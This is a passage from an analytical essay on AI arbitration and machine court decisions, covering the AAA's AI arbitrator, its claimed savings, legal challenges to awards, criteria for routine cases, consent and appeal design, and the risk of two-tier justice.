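Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", but its website tells them that a human always decides the outcome and that the AI is mainly a tool for analysis and summary. The difference could matter in California, because a preliminary decision looks very much like part of the decision-making process. Before the California bill passed, Daily Journal warned that it would make the tool "virtually unusable" there. The law professor David Horton thinks a categorical state ban might conflict with federal arbitration law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

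According to Akin's *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR* (2026), the developers trained the tool on more than 1,500 of the AAA's construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Because awards are often confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether the sample was balanced. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) warns that if past arbitrators consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, the AI may do the same.

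### Savings and challenges

The AAA estimates that the tool makes arbitration 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. It has also projected that a case which usually takes 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45, a cut of 40–50%, which does not match its first estimate. The shorter timetable looks optimistic, because filing and submissions alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks, if both sides use all the time the rules give them. Software can write an award overnight, but it does not shorten the time the parties need to gather evidence such as a builder's receipts.

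The estimates also came before any results from real cases. Akin reported the 20–25% figure in February 2026 and attributed it to trials. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had not produced an award as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA has since extended the tool to commercial disputes. A convincing estimate would compare completed cases with similar ones that went through ordinary arbitration.

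Even if the savings are real, the fee makes the tool unsuitable for the smallest claims. The builder would have to pay $2,500 to pursue a bill of about $5,000, although he might recover the fee from the homeowner as part of the award.

Courts have only begun to consider how much an arbitrator may rely on AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AAA's own tool was available. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not decide that question. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Experts quoted in Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) link the growing use of AI to an increase in challenges to awards.

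In the United States, such challenges will be hard to win. Courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased, but they generally cannot examine the reasoning. Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough by itself. After the award, the AAA's arbitrator may correct only clerical and calculation errors. If the machine misreads the contract and the human misses it, the loser will probably have to accept the result. Vos's relaxed view of machine arbitration therefore depends on the parties understanding what they give up. An award with no human signature might be easier to resist, because Amy Schmitz, another law professor, doubts that US law would enforce it.

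### What makes a case routine?

Supporters of machine decisions usually have in mind cases about small sums that depend on clear rules and documents, where a court can undo a mistake. Each of these criteria also covers some cases that a machine should probably not decide alone.

A party can lose much more than the sum in dispute. Suppose a tenant owes €900 in rent and the landlord asks the court to end the tenancy. If the tenant loses the case, she also loses her home. Courts could sort cases by the worst likely consequence for the losing side instead of by the amount claimed.

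Clear rules often have unclear exceptions. If the law allows eviction after two months of unpaid rent, software can easily count the months. But the tenant may have withheld the rent because the heating was broken, which could be a defence. A tenant without a lawyer may not know this, and software that records only dates and payments would have no information about the heating.

A file can also look complete when it isn't. If a woman signed a loan agreement because her partner threatened her, the lender will have a perfect set of documents. Vos wants courts to rely more on technology to verify evidence because he thinks it fanciful to expect human witnesses to prove every fact. But such technology could show only that the signature is hers, not that she signed freely.

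An organisation can make a case look suitable for a machine by removing the hearing, so "documents only" is not always a natural feature of the dispute. Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association announces new consumer and employment arbitration rules* (2025) reports that either party could previously insist on a hearing in consumer cases worth $25,000 or less, but the AAA now decides these cases on documents unless the arbitrator considers a hearing necessary. The AAA expects its AI arbitrator to handle consumer and employment disputes eventually.

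A city can undo a mistaken €60 parking fine by refunding it. A court can also reverse a wrongful debt judgment, but the debtor has to discover the mistake first, and many of the people sued in Los Angeles never answered the claim. By then the creditor may have taken part of the debtor's wages for a year, and a refund would not restore a flat the debtor lost because they could no longer afford it.

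The table applies the four criteria to several kinds of case.

| Case | Small sum? | Clear rule? | Are documents enough? | Easy to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine with a hidden sign | Yes | Mostly | Usually, with photographs | Yes |
| Invoice that nobody disputes | Often | Yes, if the debt is valid | Usually | Only if the debtor notices |
| Uneven bathroom tiles | Yes | No | Partly | Usually |
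| Eviction over €900 in rent | Yes | Mostly | Not always | No |
| Amount of injury compensation | Often not | Partly | Only if the medical facts are agreed | Partly |
| Custody of a child | No sum at stake | No | No | No |

Of these cases, the parking fine is the most suitable for a machine to decide. The undisputed invoice comes close, but a court would need to check that the debtor had received the claim and that the debt was legally valid. The eviction seems almost as routine as the invoice, but a mistaken eviction is hard to undo, which suggests giving more weight to whether mistakes can be undone than to the other questions.

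### Consent and a human appeal

Legislatures can require consent and allow appeals in any kind of case, and both could make up for a poor choice of which cases go to a machine. But consent means little if the alternative is intolerable. Suppose a machine would decide the builder's claim within a week, while a judge would take two years to reach it. If the builder cannot pay his suppliers, he will accept the machine whatever he thinks of it. The homeowner keeps the disputed €5,000 until the case ends, so if both parties must agree, she might refuse the machine just to gain time.

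The AAA's arrangement puts little pressure on parties to accept the AI. A party who refuses it goes to ordinary arbitration, which by the AAA's figures takes 60 to 75 days for a simple case. That wait is tolerable, so a party's agreement to use the AI is more likely to be free, at least if it is given after the dispute has arisen. A court with a two-year queue would have to shorten the queue before it could offer the same choice.

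If the machine goes first, a right of appeal has to do the work of consent. The obvious worry is that appeals will use up the savings. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine decision costs the court €20 and a hearing before a judge costs €400. If a share *a* of the parties go on to a judge, the average cost per case is

20 + 400*a*

The average cost per case is €60 if 10% of cases go to a judge and €220 if half do, which is still little more than half the cost of giving everyone a judge from the start. A court could therefore afford to make the appeal free and have the judge hear the case afresh, as Kentucky did in minor criminal cases. It could also hide the machine's ruling from the judge to prevent anchoring.

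Even a free appeal would not help the tenant if the landlord could change the locks before the hearing. At least for evictions, the machine's order could not take effect until the appeal was over. A free appeal also would not help a debtor who never opened the court's letter. Vos mentions machine decisions with human appeals as an option but thinks it raises difficult questions about where to draw the lines.

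### Machines for the poor and judges for the rich

If courts send small cases to machines and keep large ones for judges, they may create two classes of justice. Gorer raises this concern about arbitration, where expensive disputes might keep getting careful human attention while cheaper ones go to AI. People with little money tend to have disputes about small amounts, so assigning cases by the amount in dispute also sorts people by wealth. €900 in rent might be most of a tenant's monthly income but a trivial amount to a company that owns 3,000 flats.

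Vos says the public now expects justice to be equally available to the least and the most privileged. He believes this expectation is one of the pressures that will lead courts to adopt machines, because courts cannot meet it with judges alone.

The objection is weaker where poor people have a right to a human judge but get almost nothing from it. Software that reliably rejected claims for expired debts would protect the people sued in Los Angeles better than the court's hurried staff do.

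A government can also improve a bad human process by hiring more judges, though it will be less inclined to do so once it has a cheap machine. The strength of this objection depends on the country. Pakistan would need more than ten times as many judges per person to match the EU, which is hardly possible in the near future, whereas a rich country with a two-year queue has usually chosen not to spend the money. Poorer countries may also get worse machines. Vos points out that American models serve the UK well but are less comprehensive for places with many languages, such as India and much of Africa.

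A company that files 10,000 debt claims a year would also have an advantage over each debtor, because it could learn from the results which wording the machine accepts and adjust its claims, while the debtor deals with it only once. Courts could limit this advantage by letting software reject a creditor's claim or send it back for correction, but requiring a judge for any order to pay. The court would save less time, but the machine could not order a debtor to pay money she did not owe.

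Governments could also begin with litigants who would not be seriously harmed by a wrong decision. The AAA started with construction disputes, many of them between businesses, before turning its attention to consumers and employees. A state that trusts its software could let it decide claims against the state itself, such as contractors' unpaid invoices and late tax refunds, if an independent body ran the system. If ministries then appealed most of the rulings they lost, tenants would have good reason to ask for a human judge in their own cases.
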